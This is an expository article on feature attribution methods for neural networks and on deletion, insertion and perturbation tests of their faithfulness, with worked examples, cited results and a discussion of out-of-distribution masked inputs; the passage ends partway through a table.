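# Deletion and perturbation tests of input attributions and the out-of-distribution objection

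## Input attributions and the idea of testing them by removing inputs

An input attribution gives each feature of a model's input a score for how much it mattered to one of the model's outputs. A feature may be a pixel in a photograph, a word in a sentence, a column in a table or a retrieved passage in a language model's prompt. People use attributions to find out what a model's decisions depend on. Deletion and perturbation tests check an attribution by removing or altering the features it ranks highest, running the model again and measuring how much the output changes.

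In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball and recorded an image classifier's output at each position. The probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face. When it hid the face but not the ball, the most probable label became "tennis ball". An attribution for the label "pomeranian" should therefore give the pixels of the face high scores. A picture of an attribution's scores, with strong colours for high scores, is called a saliency map or heatmap.

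The same test works on text, with words removed instead of pixels. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased single words from strongly positive lines in film reviews and scored each word by the relative change in the log-likelihood that a network gave to the correct label. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", "bonehead" scored −0.82, where a negative score means that the network did better without the word. The scores depend on the network as well as the sentence, so two networks can have different scores for the same word and both scores can be right. Averaged over the test examples that contain it, "greatest" scored 9.46 for one network and 0.74 for a simpler one trained on the same data.

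### How the main methods compute their scores

Several methods work backwards from the output through the network. One is gradient saliency, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied to image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). It scores a pixel by the size of the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel. In a linear model this derivative is the pixel's weight, but in a deep network it describes only the effect of very small changes to the image. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero.

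Derivatives have a blind spot wherever the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, although $x$ is responsible for the whole output. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$ that stands for absence, such as a black image, and adds up the derivatives along the straight line from there to the real input $x$:

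$$\text{score}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the two outputs. In the example, $x$ now gets its full score of 1.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, divides the output score among the neurons one layer down in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats the division layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) designed it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* so that the total stays the same at every layer. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) report in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that, apart from adjustments for numerical stability, LRP's original rules give gradient times input up to a scaling factor.

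The other methods change the input and observe the output, so they need no access to the inside of the model. Occlusion, the grey-square procedure of Zeiler and Fergus, scores a region by how much the output drops when the square covers it. LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), makes many copies of the input with random words missing or random patches greyed out. It runs the model on all of them and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies nearest the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the scores.

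SHAP takes its scores from a rule in game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, score a feature by the change in the model's expected output when that feature becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. If $v(S)$ is the value function, meaning the expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known, and $N$ is the set of all $d$ features, then

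$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) darkens random parts of an image, thousands of pixels at a time, and scores each pixel by the model's average output over the versions that keep that pixel. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that this description is exact only for masks that either keep a pixel unchanged or remove it entirely. In practice, RISE smooths its masks, so many pixels are partly dimmed.

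### Why the scores need a test

These methods often disagree, as two small functions show. The first is $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the smaller of two numbers, at the point (1, 3). The second is $1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$ at the point (1, 1), where either input alone is enough to bring the output to its maximum of 1. Throughout, an absent input has the value zero.

| Method | Scores for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) | Scores for $1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$ at (1, 1) |
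|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Gradient times input | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| Occlusion, one input at a time | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley values | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

For the second function, a pair of zeros looks plainly wrong, because the two inputs together account for the whole output. The first function is harder to judge. The smaller input alone determines the result, which supports scores of 1 and 0, but removing either input would make the result zero, which supports equal scores. Sundararajan and colleagues, who compared integrated gradients with Shapley values on this function, thought that preferring one answer over the other was somewhat subjective.

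Practitioners have the same problem with real models. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of them, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. One recalled a loan denial where one explanation showed bankruptcy counting towards the denial and another showed it counting against. In a follow-up study, 24 data scientists saw pairs of conflicting explanations and had to choose between them. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

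Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the question of which of two attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, because each method makes its own assumptions about what it means for an input to be absent and what to compare against. This fits the $\min$ example well. It is less helpful to the analyst with the loan denial, who has to act on one of the two explanations. It also gives no way to detect a method whose scores have little to do with the model under any set of assumptions.

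Researchers can sometimes test attributions against a known right answer. Ribeiro and colleagues trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees on product reviews so that no prediction used more than ten features, and they could read the features that mattered directly from the models. LIME recovered over 90% of these features on average. But this test works only because the models were simple enough to understand without LIME. Krishna and colleagues note that the true importances are typically unavailable for the complex models that people want explained.

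Researchers can instead rely on human judgement, by asking whether a heatmap looks sensible or measuring how much of it falls inside a box drawn by hand around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues object that this compares the map with a person's idea of the object, while the classifier may rely on the grass to detect a cow or on the road to detect a car. A map that correctly highlights the road would then score badly. The same problem occurs even in clean images of single digits. Bach and colleagues found that the blank space at the top of a handwritten 4 was strong evidence for "4", since a stroke there would close the loop and make a 9. Marking only the ink as the object would leave this evidence out.

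Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. A heatmap centred on the animal's face would have looked more sensible than one highlighting the snow, but it would have misled viewers about how the classifier worked. The researchers then showed ten of the predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

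### Faithfulness and the removal test

Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model's output depends on, even when the model is wrong. If a wolf classifier relies on snow in the background, a heatmap that highlights the snow is faithful, although the classifier is wrong to rely on it. Faithfulness in this sense is also local. Ribeiro and colleagues ask that an explanation match the model's behaviour near the input being explained, and a feature that matters there may matter little across the whole dataset.

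Removal tests measure faithfulness on the assumption that removing a feature should change the output if the feature mattered and change it little if it did not. The tester needs a removal operator, a rule that takes an input and a set of features to remove and produces a new input, called a masked input, that the model can process. The rule might paint the chosen pixels of a photograph grey or delete the chosen words from a sentence.

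This form of the test goes back to the pixel flipping of Bach and colleagues. They used handwritten digits whose pixels ranged from −1 to 1, with nearly all of them close to one end or the other, so multiplying a pixel by −1 swapped black and white. They computed LRP scores for about two thousand threes and fours, then flipped pixels in an order based on those scores. The network's prediction for the true digit fell steeply when they flipped the highest-scoring pixels first, but only very slowly when they started with the pixels whose scores were closest to zero. The high-scoring pixels also made visual sense, since flipping them in a 3 tended to turn it into an 8.

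This showed that LRP's scores could separate pixels that mattered to the network from pixels that did not. It did not show that LRP was better than other methods, and Bach and colleagues conceded that digits were a mildly favourable choice for theirs. The same year, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) extended the procedure to colour photographs in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. They had noticed that people could say whether a heatmap looked good, but the field had no objective measure of its quality. On three large image collections, LRP beat gradient saliency and deconvolution, an older backward method. The two teams overlapped heavily, so the people who proposed LRP also designed the test. This does not justify dismissing the result, but it makes the details of the test more important.

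Li and colleagues relied on the same assumption in their erasure experiments on text, but they erased a word to compute its score, whereas pixel flipping tests scores produced by another method. They also trained a second model to find the smallest set of words whose removal would change the network's decision, extending the analysis from single words to groups.

Later work on text models commonly reports two numbers, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's output for its predicted label when the tester removes the top-ranked features, and sufficiency is the fall when the tester keeps only those features. Suppose a model gives a review a 0.90 probability of being positive, 0.30 without the five top-ranked words, and 0.85 on those five words alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05. Both are good results, because a faithful attribution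 should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. For images, testers usually remove or add pixels step by step and plot the model's output as a curve.

Removing inputs one at a time can underrate features that can substitute for each other, and no choice of removal operator fixes this. In the second function of the table, setting either input to zero changes nothing, but setting both to zero takes the output from 1 to 0. Shrikumar and colleagues use a network of this kind to demonstrate the problem. Ribeiro and colleagues found it in practice when a procedure that removed one word at a time recovered far fewer of the truly important features from decision trees than LIME did, because changing a single feature often had no effect on the prediction. Removing several features together avoids some of this problem, but the result can then no longer be attributed to any one of them.

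Removing inputs creates another difficulty, because the altered input may be unlike those the model was trained on. Developers train a model on a large but limited collection of examples. The training distribution is the range of inputs that collection represents, such as ordinary photographs for an image classifier or complete sentences for a model of film reviews. An input unlike these is out-of-distribution. The model still returns an output, because it computes one for any input of the right format, but nothing in its training made that output sensible. A photograph with grey patches scattered across it may well be out-of-distribution. If the output then drops, the cause may be the loss of an important feature or the strangeness of the damaged picture. Sundararajan and colleagues had already raised this worry about these tests in 2017.

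## Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve plots a model's output as a tester removes the features of an input, highest-ranked first. For an insertion curve, the tester starts from an empty input and puts the features back in the same order. If the ranking is faithful, the deletion curve should fall early and the insertion curve should rise early. The area under each curve is a single number, so researchers can average it over thousands of inputs and compare attribution methods.

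### How to compute the curves

The tester first runs the model on the whole input and picks an output to track, usually the probability of the predicted class. The test tracks that class throughout, even if another becomes more probable. The tester then sorts the features by attribution score, removes the top one (or the top batch, in a large image), runs the model on the masked input and records the output. Each further round also removes the next feature, until none are left or the tester reaches a preset limit.

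Let $f$ be the output, $x$ an input with $d$ features, $T_k$ the $k$ highest-ranked features and $B_k$ the $k$ lowest-ranked. Write $x_{\setminus S}$ for the masked input that results from removing the features in $S$. The area under a curve is roughly the average of its points, which gives three scores:

$$\text{Del}_{\text{most}} = \frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d} f(x_{\setminus T_k}) \qquad \text{Del}_{\text{least}} = \frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d} f(x_{\setminus B_k}) \qquad \text{Ins} = \frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d} f(x_{\setminus B_{d-k}})$$

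The first curve comes from removing the most relevant features first, and a good attribution makes it low. The second comes from removing the least relevant features first, and the third comes from inserting the most relevant features first. A good attribution makes both high.

Samek and colleagues used the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, which is the average drop from the starting output over $L$ removal steps:

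$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L} \bigl[f(x) - f(x_{\setminus T_k})\bigr]$$

They then averaged this over all images. For a single input, if removal continues until no features remain, AOPC equals $f(x) - \text{Del}_{\text{most}}$, so higher is better. When comprehensiveness and sufficiency are averaged over every possible number of top features, comprehensiveness is the AOPC with the most relevant features removed first, and sufficiency is the AOPC with the least relevant removed first.

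An example is the function $f = 0.1 + 0.4a + 0.3b + 0.2cd$, with all four inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0. $c$ and $d$ matter only together, because their product is zero if either is zero. A sensible attribution ranks $a$ first, then $b$, then $c$ and $d$ in either order.

| Procedure | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a, b, c, d | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.42 |
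| Delete d, c, b, a | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| Insert a, b, c, d | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The AOPC for the first row is 1.0 − 0.42 = 0.58. The mean AOPC over all 24 possible deletion orders is about 0.52, so the ranking does better than chance.

The last row is the second row read backwards. After two insertions the input contains $a$ and $b$, which is also what remains after deleting $d$ and $c$. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, state the general rule that inserting the $k$ most important features gives the same input as removing all the others. An insertion curve and a least-relevant-first deletion curve therefore use the same inputs in opposite order, and their scores are equal.

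This holds only if both curves use the same removal operator and run to the end. Gevaert and colleagues stop after 15% of the pixels so that the masked images don't differ too much from real ones. As a result, their insertion test uses nearly empty images, while their least-relevant-first deletion test uses nearly complete ones. Petsiuk and colleagues, who gave the deletion and insertion scores their usual form, set deleted pixels to zero but insert pixels into a blurred copy of the image, so their two curves are not mirror images either.

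Small differences in how the curve is averaged also change the score. With the trapezium rule, which gives the two end points half weight, the deletion score in the example is 0.39 instead of 0.42. Gevaert and colleagues leave out the untouched input, which would give a score of 0.28. These gaps shrink as the number of steps grows, but they matter for short texts.

The curves depend only on the order of the scores. In the example, occlusion gives $c$ and $d$ 0.2 each and Shapley values give them 0.1 each, yet both methods produce the same curve. Checking the sizes of the scores requires a different measure, such as infidelity, which compares the drops the scores predict with the actual drops.

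### Redundant features

Features that can substitute for each other make a curve misleading even when the masked inputs are in-distribution. For example, if $f = \max(a, b)$, both inputs are 1 and the baseline is 0, the deletion curve is 1, 1, 0 whichever input is removed first, because either one alone keeps the output at 1. The flat first step looks the same as the removal of a feature that the model ignores.

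The trouble grows when there really are ignored features. Add two inputs, $c$ and $d$, that have no effect on the output, and compare three rankings:

| Ranking | Deletion score (lower is better) | Insertion score (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| a, c, d, b | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| c, a, b, d | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

The second ranking puts a correct feature first but $b$ last, so $b$ keeps the output high until the final deletion. This gives it the worst possible deletion score and the best possible insertion score. The third ranking puts a useless feature first and still gets a better deletion score than the second. A common way to combine the two scores is to subtract one from the other, which gives zero for both rankings. Random rankings also average zero, because reversing any order swaps its deletion and insertion scores.

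In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) trace such conflicts to an ambiguity in what an explanation claims. Naming a set of features can mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to support it. In the example, $a$ is enough to produce the output, but the output does not depend on it while $b$ is present. Shanklin et al. prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that testers should choose a measure based on what the explanation is for. That is reasonable for someone with a definite purpose, but it leaves no general answer to which attribution method is most faithful.

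For some models, no ranking gives the best feature set at every size. With $f = \max(0.6a,\, bc)$ and all inputs at 1, the best single feature to keep is $a$, which gives 0.6, but the best pair is $b$ and $c$, which gives 1. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, show that if the best set of each size contains the best set of the size below, the ranking with the largest insertion area gives the best set at every size. They concede that this condition is arguably unrealistic for many real models. When it fails, the ranking with the largest area is a compromise between set sizes. In the example, the insertion score is highest with $a$ first, although removing $a$ from the full input doesn't change the output.

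### The first large comparisons

Samek and colleagues compared LRP with deconvolution and gradient saliency on 5,040 photographs from each of three collections: SUN397 and MIT Places, which show scenes, and ILSVRC2012, a part of ImageNet that mostly shows objects. They divided every image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced the squares with uniformly random values, most relevant first, stopping after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image. They repeated the process ten times to even out the effect of the random values.

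LRP had the largest AOPC on every collection, and deconvolution came second. Gradient saliency did worse than a random order on SUN397, though it began clearly above random on MIT Places. The same network classified both collections but was trained only on MIT Places. Samek and colleagues suggested that its derivatives were unreliable on SUN397 because those images lay outside its training data. All the methods beat the random order by a larger margin on ILSVRC2012, which the researchers attributed to its less cluttered images. In a cluttered scene, evidence for the right label is almost everywhere, so even a random order soon removes some of it.

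Petsiuk and colleagues tested RISE on ImageNet with two standard image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. They compared it with LIME, occlusion (the sliding window in the table) and Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap by using gradients to weight the channels of the network's last convolutional layer.

| Method | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
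| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE scored best in every column, but not always by much. On VGG16 deletion, it beat LIME by 0.0034, while the standard deviation of its own score between runs was 0.0025. Its insertion leads were far larger than that variation.

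Scores from different papers are not interchangeable, even for the same method and the same kind of network. Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, measured an insertion score of 0.554 for RISE on ResNet50, against 0.727 in 2018. They started from a black image instead of a blurred one and used different software and a sample of 1,000 images, so the gap has more than one possible cause. LIME had the second-best deletion score on ResNet50 in 2018, after RISE, but the worst of all the methods in the 2022 test.

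Novello and colleagues also found that the form of a heatmap affects the two scores in opposite ways. Refining the grid on which their own method computes its scores from 6 by 6 to 10 by 10 sharpened the maps and improved the deletion score from 0.097 to 0.090, but worsened the insertion score from 0.402 to 0.340. Their explanation is that a sharp map marks the few regions whose removal hurts the prediction most, whereas a spread-out map also includes surroundings that help the model when the tester rebuilds the image. RISE produces spread-out maps, and in their tests it led on insertion and lagged on deletion.

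### How researchers use the curves now

Deletion and insertion scores are still the usual way to compare heatmap methods, and many papers now report several variants. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports deletion, insertion and the difference between them, and also measures how a classifier's accuracy over the whole test set falls as the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked regions are removed. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removes an image's 196 patches one by one, once starting with the most relevant and once starting with the least relevant, and subtracts the area under the first curve from the area under the second. On ImageNet, AGCAM did slightly better than the paper's own method, BiCAM, on the most-relevant-first area (0.161 against 0.165), but BiCAM did better on the difference (0.382 against 0.369).

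Researchers also use the test on models that answer questions about images. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies it to a model's written reasoning. The tester keeps the generated text fixed, sorts the image and question tokens (the small units into which the model divides its input) into at most 20 groups and removes one group at a time. Grouping reduces the number of model runs but treats all tokens in a group as equally important.

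Applied papers often use a random order as a control. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), Grad-CAM scored 0.081 on deletion and 0.888 on insertion over 200 images, against 0.211 and 0.605 for the random control. The paper takes this as confirmation that the network relies on the highlighted region, but the comparison supports only the weaker claim that the ranking contains some information about which parts of the image affect the network's output. If the hand is usually near the middle of the picture, a map that always highlighted the middle would probably beat a random order too.

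Some methods are now trained to optimise the measure directly. Møller and colleagues built a network that learns to produce heatmaps with a large insertion area. Averaged over four image classifiers, its insertion score minus its deletion score was 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.294 for gradient saliency, although it came only fifth on VGG16. A method that optimises a score will tend to do well on that score, so the result is weak evidence of faithfulness unless other tests agree. In another test, randomising the classifier's weights changed the maps almost completely, as it should if the maps depend on the classifier. In a third test, on ResNet50, removing 17% of the input in the new method's order changed a prediction, compared with 24% in RISE's order. This third test also sets features to zero, so it shares any weakness of the deletion curve.

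### Comparing different models

Besides comparing attribution methods on the same model, researchers use AOPC to ask whether one model is easier to explain than another, but the raw scores can be badly misleading for this purpose. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, found eleven papers at leading machine learning venues that made such comparisons. They showed the problem with four small functions of four inputs, all set to 1, and worked out the lowest and highest AOPC that any ranking could reach. They leave the untouched input out of the average, which would make the AOPC in the earlier example 0.725 instead of 0.58.

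| Function | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| $0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| $0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| $0.7(x_1 \text{ or } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ or } x_4)$ | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| $0.7(x_1 \text{ and } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ and } x_4)$ | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The correct scores for the two linear functions are known because each input contributes exactly its weight. A perfect attribution gets 0.75 on the first but 0.90 on the second, because the second concentrates its weight on fewer inputs. In the "or" function, a tester has to remove both members of a pair before the output falls, while in the "and" function removing one is enough. As a result, even the worst ranking for the "and" function scores higher than the best ranking for the "or" function.

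Differences in models' starting confidence are a simpler reason for caution. If one model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.95 and another gives 0.60, the second tends to have a smaller area under its deletion curve regardless of the attribution. To account for this, *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) sorts detections into bins by starting strength and compares two kinds of scene only within each bin. *Saliency-R1* (2026) rescales the output so that the blank image and the original image serve as fixed reference points. Another option is to divide the area by the starting confidence.

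These corrections can give conflicting results. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) compared an image classifier with versions that had most of their weights pruned. In pruned models that had then learned to imitate the original, the insertion score was higher when measured as a gain over random heatmaps but lower when divided by starting confidence. Such corrections also do not help with the problem that Edin and colleagues describe. All four of their functions start at 1 and end at 0, so rescaling by the start or by both end points would leave every number in the table unchanged.

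Their own remedy, normalised AOPC, places each score between the limits for that model and that input:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}{\text{AOPC}_{\text{highest}} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}$$

If higher is better, the best possible ranking now scores 1 and the worst scores 0 on every model. Finding the limits exactly requires trying every order of the features, which is feasible only for very short texts. For longer texts, the researchers use beam search, which builds orders one feature at a time and keeps only the most promising few at each step.

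Edin and colleagues tested this on twelve text classifiers with eight attribution methods. For short restaurant and business reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 would be close to perfect on the first and poor on the second. Normalising changed the ranking of models much more than the ranking of methods within a model. For comprehensiveness on a collection of news articles, the rank correlation between raw and normalised results (1 means an identical order) was 0.25 across models and 0.90 across methods. The opposite happened in one of the ten comparisons, sufficiency on a collection of sentence pairs, where the order of the models did not change. A researcher who only wants to rank methods on one model can therefore usually do without the correction, though Edin and colleagues caution that they tested too few cases to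 rule out exceptions.

This also matters for an early use of AOPC. Samek and colleagues found that AOPC rose along with accuracy as a small image classifier trained, and suggested that heatmap quality could help people judge a network without labelled test data. But a network at two stages of training is in effect two models with different limits, so some of the rise may have come from changes in how the network used its inputs rather than from better heatmaps.

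Normalising takes a lot of computation. With five orders kept at each step, a text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes on a powerful graphics processor, and the news articles needed a thousand orders at each step. Normalising also doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because the search for the limits runs the model on masked texts. If a model reacts erratically to certain combinations of masked words, the search will pick out the orders that trigger those reactions, and those orders will set the limits.

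## Tests that perturb random groups of inputs

A deletion curve depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot detect when an attribution ranks the features correctly but exaggerates their effects. A second type of test uses the scores to predict how much the output will change when features are removed. If two features have scores of 0.3 and 0.1, removing both should lower the output by 0.4. The tester removes many groups of features, usually chosen at random, and compares the predicted change with the actual change for each group.

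For the four-input model from the deletion curves, $f = 0.1 + 0.4a + 0.3b + 0.2cd$, again with all inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give the scores 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. According to these scores, removing $c$ alone should lower the output by 0.1, but the actual drop is 0.2 because the product $cd$ falls to zero. Removing $c$ and $d$ together also lowers the output by 0.2, which exactly matches the sum of their scores, 0.1 + 0.1. So the same scores can be right or wrong depending on which inputs the tester removes together.

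### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, turn this gap into a single number. Let $I$ be a random perturbation that the tester subtracts from the input $x$, and let $\Phi$ be the attribution. Infidelity is the expected squared gap between the predicted and actual change:

$$\text{INFD}(\Phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(I^\top \Phi - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

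A lower score is better. To remove a feature, the tester sets its entry in $I$ to the feature's value minus the baseline. Features that stay have an entry of zero.

The formula multiplies each score by the size of the change in its feature, so the scores here are rates, measured per unit of change. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference between rates and contributions with two investments, $100,000 that grows by a factor of 1.05 and $1,000 that grows by a factor of 10. The first contributes more to the final capital, $105,000 against $10,000, despite its lower rate. Integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values are contributions, so for them the tester adds up the scores of the removed features. In the four-input model every input is 1, so the two kinds of score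 are equal.

The attribution with the lowest infidelity has a simple form. Write $\Delta(I)$ for the actual change $f(x) - f(x - I)$. Infidelity is then the average squared error of a linear prediction of $\Delta(I)$, and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[I\,(I^\top\Phi - \Delta(I))\bigr] = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Phi^* = \bigl(\mathbb{E}[I I^\top]\bigr)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[I\,\Delta(I)]$$

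This is ordinary least-squares regression without an intercept, with the perturbations as predictors and the output changes as responses. The inverse exists only if the perturbations vary enough to determine every score. If a tester always replaces the whole input with the same baseline, there is only one equation for all the scores, and any attribution with the right total satisfies it.

The best attribution therefore depends on the distribution of the perturbations. Yeh and colleagues show that four choices lead back to familiar methods:

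| Perturbation | Attribution with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| Set one feature at a time to zero | Occlusion |
| Change one feature at a time by a vanishingly small amount | The gradient |
| Replace the whole input with one baseline | Any attribution whose scores sum to the total change, such as integrated gradients |
| Set groups of all sizes to zero, with special weights | Shapley values |

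In the last row, a group of $s$ out of $d$ features has weight proportional to $(d-1)/\bigl[\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)\bigr]$. The weight is infinite when $s = d$, which forces the scores to sum to the full change.

Asking which method has the lowest infidelity therefore makes sense only if the perturbations are specified. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) extends the point to eight methods, including LIME, occlusion and integrated gradients. All eight fit a simple approximation to the model in a neighbourhood of the input, and they differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure the error. No method can be best in every neighbourhood. For this reason, Sarpong and Commey list the perturbation distribution among the five choices that define an attribution, and ask researchers to report it.

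### Sensitivity-n and faithfulness correlation

Ancona and colleagues came to the same kind of test after getting an odd result from a deletion curve. They removed pixels from a handwritten zero, once in the order of occlusion's scores and once in the order of integrated gradients' scores. Occlusion's order lowered the output faster at first, but integrated gradients did better from about 20 pixels onwards. They suspected that occlusion better described each pixel in isolation, while integrated gradients better described many pixels together.

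Ancona and colleagues defined a property called sensitivity-n. An attribution satisfies it if, for every group of $n$ features, the scores in the group sum to the change in output from setting the whole group to zero. Occlusion satisfies sensitivity-1 by construction. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline satisfies the property when $n$ is the total number of features. Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the five methods they studied satisfies it for every $n$ unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per feature can't record how features interact. When the model does behave linearly, all five methods give the same scores.

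Since exact equality is out of reach, they measure how closely the two quantities move together over random groups $S$ of size $n$:

$$\operatorname{corr}_{|S| = n}\Bigl(\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})\Bigr)$$

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use the same formula but allow any baseline in place of zero. They call the measure faithfulness, and later authors call it faithfulness correlation. It differs little from sensitivity-n in practice, except that researchers report sensitivity-n as a curve over many group sizes and faithfulness correlation at one fixed size.

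For single removals in the four-input model, the predicted drops are 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the actual drops are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The correlation is about 0.99, although two of the four predictions are half the actual drops. Doubling every score would leave the correlation unchanged. Adding a constant to every score would too, because all the groups have the same size and their totals would shift equally. For example, subtracting 0.2 from every score gives 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.1, which have the same correlation even though they wrongly imply that $c$ and $d$ lower the output.

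Correlation at a fixed group size cannot establish the sign of a score. This weakens Ancona and colleagues' conclusion, based on correlations close to 1, that the methods can correctly identify features that count against a class. They have better evidence from the handwritten zero, where the output rose when they removed pixels with negative scores.

Infidelity, at least as defined above, catches errors of scale and sign. In their experiments, however, Yeh and colleagues first multiplied each attribution by the constant that best fit the actual changes, because different methods produce scores on very different scales. In the version of this scaling that Gevaert and colleagues write out, the constant can be negative, so an attribution with every sign reversed gets the same infidelity as the original.

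In their formal comparison of faithfulness measures, Shanklin and colleagues describe each measure by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to judge the model's response to each, and how to combine the judgements.

| Measure | Altered inputs | Judgement for each | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Any specified distribution of perturbations | Squared gap between predicted and actual change | Mean |
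| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of one size, replaced by a baseline | The pair of predicted and actual change | Pearson correlation |

They class both as correspondence criteria, which test whether the scores match the changes in output. Comprehensiveness and the AOPC belong to a different class because they test only whether disturbing the top-ranked features changes the output.

An example from their appendix shows how far the classes can diverge. Removing each of four features alone lowers a model's output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. An attribution with those scores has zero infidelity for single removals, but it has the worst comprehensiveness and sufficiency of the three attributions in the example. Removing its top two features together lowers the output by 14, while removing its bottom two together lowers it by 19.

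### Choosing which groups to remove

The four-input model has the same dependence. For each group size, the table gives the scores that minimise infidelity when every group has that size, and the infidelity of two fixed attributions.

| Features removed together | Best scores for a, b, c, d | Infidelity of occlusion (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) | Infidelity of Shapley values (0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
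| 1 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.20 | 0 | 0.0050 |
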